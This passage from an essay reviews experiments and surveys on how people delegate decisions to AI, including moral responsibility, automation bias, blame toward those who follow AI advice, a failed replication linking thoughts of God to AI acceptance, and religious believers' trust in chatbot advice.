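The second experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomly told some participants that the choice was real and others that it was hypothetical. Delegation to the AI rose from 26% to 30% when the choice was real, while delegation to a person fell from 21% to 16%. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the choice was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was hypothetical (2.63). Participants who could delegate only to a person rated AI the same in both cases.

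The difference is small, but it is a problem for anyone who defends deferring to AI on the grounds that it performs better. In the first experiment, 44% of the people who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, although they had no information about its quality. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into believing in the AI because the belief makes it easier to hand over a hard choice. A tired doctor might sincerely believe her diagnostic system is better than she is, partly because believing it lets her go home on time. She can guard against this by deciding what evidence would satisfy her before she looks at the system's results.

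People may also hand over a small part of an act to feel better about the rest. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, each participant divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT, which would tell the stranger the code needed to collect the money, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% involved it anyway, and they gave significantly less than the others. Generous people were more likely to choose the AI, so the difference was not simply a result of selfish people choosing it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving the AI relieved participants of some of the moral burden of keeping the money.

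Other research has found the opposite. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński of ethically questionable marketing decisions. When AI was involved, managers felt more responsible and did not try to shift the blame to it. Professional duties might explain the difference, since managers expect to answer for their campaigns, unlike strangers in an online experiment, who expect to answer for very little. If so, the doctor is less likely than the believer to lose her sense of responsibility.

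People's own reports may also differ from other measures. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people working beside a virtual partner said they felt less control than when they worked alone. Yet they also perceived less time between their action and its result, which psychologists treat as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

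People may also claim responsibility without fully accepting it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which discusses earlier research on algorithmic advice, describes an "illusion of undivided responsibility". People say that a mistake would clearly be their own because they made the final decision, but in practice they often feel able to shift part of the responsibility to the system or its designers. A defender of answerable deference wants people to say that the mistake would be their own and mean it. Checking the system and repairing the harm when it goes wrong are better signs that they mean it than saying so.

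### Accepting answers without checking

Automation bias is accepting a system's output without adequate checking. A lawyer who relied on AI tools submitted court documents with false information in October 2024, and a judge recommended a $15,000 fine. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) mentions this case and several like it, and cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people's answers to the trolley problem. Most people who read advice in favour of sacrificing one person agreed with it.

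According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, people often give AI recommendations substantial weight even when they know that the models sometimes err. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval.

This problem affects the no-delegation reading as much as its rival. Suppose the doctor only consults the system, but sees its verdict before she reads the scan. If she then finds the scan clear, she may not know whether she judged it herself or merely agreed. Writing down her own finding first would only partly help, because she could still give up a correct finding after seeing the system's, as some physicians did in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

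People are also worse at checking answers they like. Hüholt and Szech cite research in which participants left a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefited them. If a chatbot's answer permits a loan the believer wants, he has less reason to look for a mistake than if it forbids the loan. He could ask himself whether he would have accepted an unfavourable answer on the same evidence, or have his teacher check the favourable answers.

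### Whom other people blame

Leib and colleagues tested whether following AI advice protects a person from punishment. They had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, from GPT-4 or another person, to make either the selfish or the generous choice. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person who made it, taking away three points for every point they spent.

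The evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points on people who had been selfish without advice, 4.3 on people who had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 on people who had been selfish after reading advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from the AI or a person made no significant difference.

The evaluators held selfish people who had followed an AI more responsible than those who had followed a human adviser, but did not punish them more. *The algorithm let them do it* reports a similar result for biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. Observers held the decision-maker less responsible if either an AI or a human adviser had contributed, and the reduction was about the same for both.

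Saying "the machine told me to" seems to make other people somewhat more lenient. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, it reduced the punishment by about a fifth. Classical commentators on Quran 16:25 allow followers no such reduction. A believer whose friends are understanding about a bad loan therefore can't infer that God will be too.

Ignoring advice carries a risk too. The evaluators spent slightly more on punishing generous people who had rejected selfish advice than on punishing generous people who had received none, so they seem to have penalised defiance even when it did some good. A doctor who overrules her AI system might reasonably worry that people will judge her more harshly if she is wrong. She could then start agreeing with it to protect herself, which is a bad reason to defer. The comparison is loose, because a doctor who misses a tumour does so unknowingly, unlike the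 participants who chose to be selfish.

### Whether thinking about God makes people accept AI

If faith made religious people more accepting of AI, they might need to be particularly careful about it. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants. People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, and less inclined to rely on a human's, about such things as films, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Their explanation was that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. Karataş and Cutright also found support in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use automated financial advisers.

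Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the result in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* They repeated the five experiments that had been run online, following the original procedures closely, and found no statistically significant effect. FORRT's replication database entry, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four, where zero means no relationship.

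Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why their results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright suggested that the difference might come from how well participants had followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two further studies in Japan, with 288 participants in total. Writing about God made people feel smaller, as in the original research, but did not change their views of human imperfection or their preferences about AI.

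A believer shouldn't conclude much from the 2023 findings. Even if they were right, they would concern willingness to consider a recommendation, which is very different from letting a machine decide.

### What believers say about trusting AI

Surveys provide better evidence of believers' attitudes, though most of it comes from American Christians. The research company Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later for *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026). Among practising Christians, 48% said they would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, compared with 12% of pastors.

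Barna also asked whether spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor". According to Christianity Daily, 34% of practising Christians agreed somewhat or strongly, compared with 29% of other Christians and 27% of non-Christians. But 60% of practising Christians disagreed, and 83% were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture.

A person can trust advice somewhat and still weigh it carefully, so these figures do not measure how many believers would defer to AI, and they may not even measure how many ask it for advice. In another report on faith and AI, Barna found that questions about faith ranked near the bottom of practising Christians' actual uses of AI.

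Zheng and colleagues asked about behaviour more directly, in March and September 2025: "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Answers tended to be higher among people who prayed and attended services more often. The correlation was moderate, a little over 0.3 in both studies, and many devout people don't fit the pattern.

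In the second study, respect for authority did not explain the link between being religious and turning to chatbots once the researchers took other factors into account. The link was stronger among people who had easy access to other, non-religious sources of moral advice, which gives little support to the idea that believers use chatbots because they have nobody else to ask. Many of them seem to be adding a chatbot to the advisers they already consult. That could be acceptable even on a strict no-delegation reading, if they still decide for themselves.
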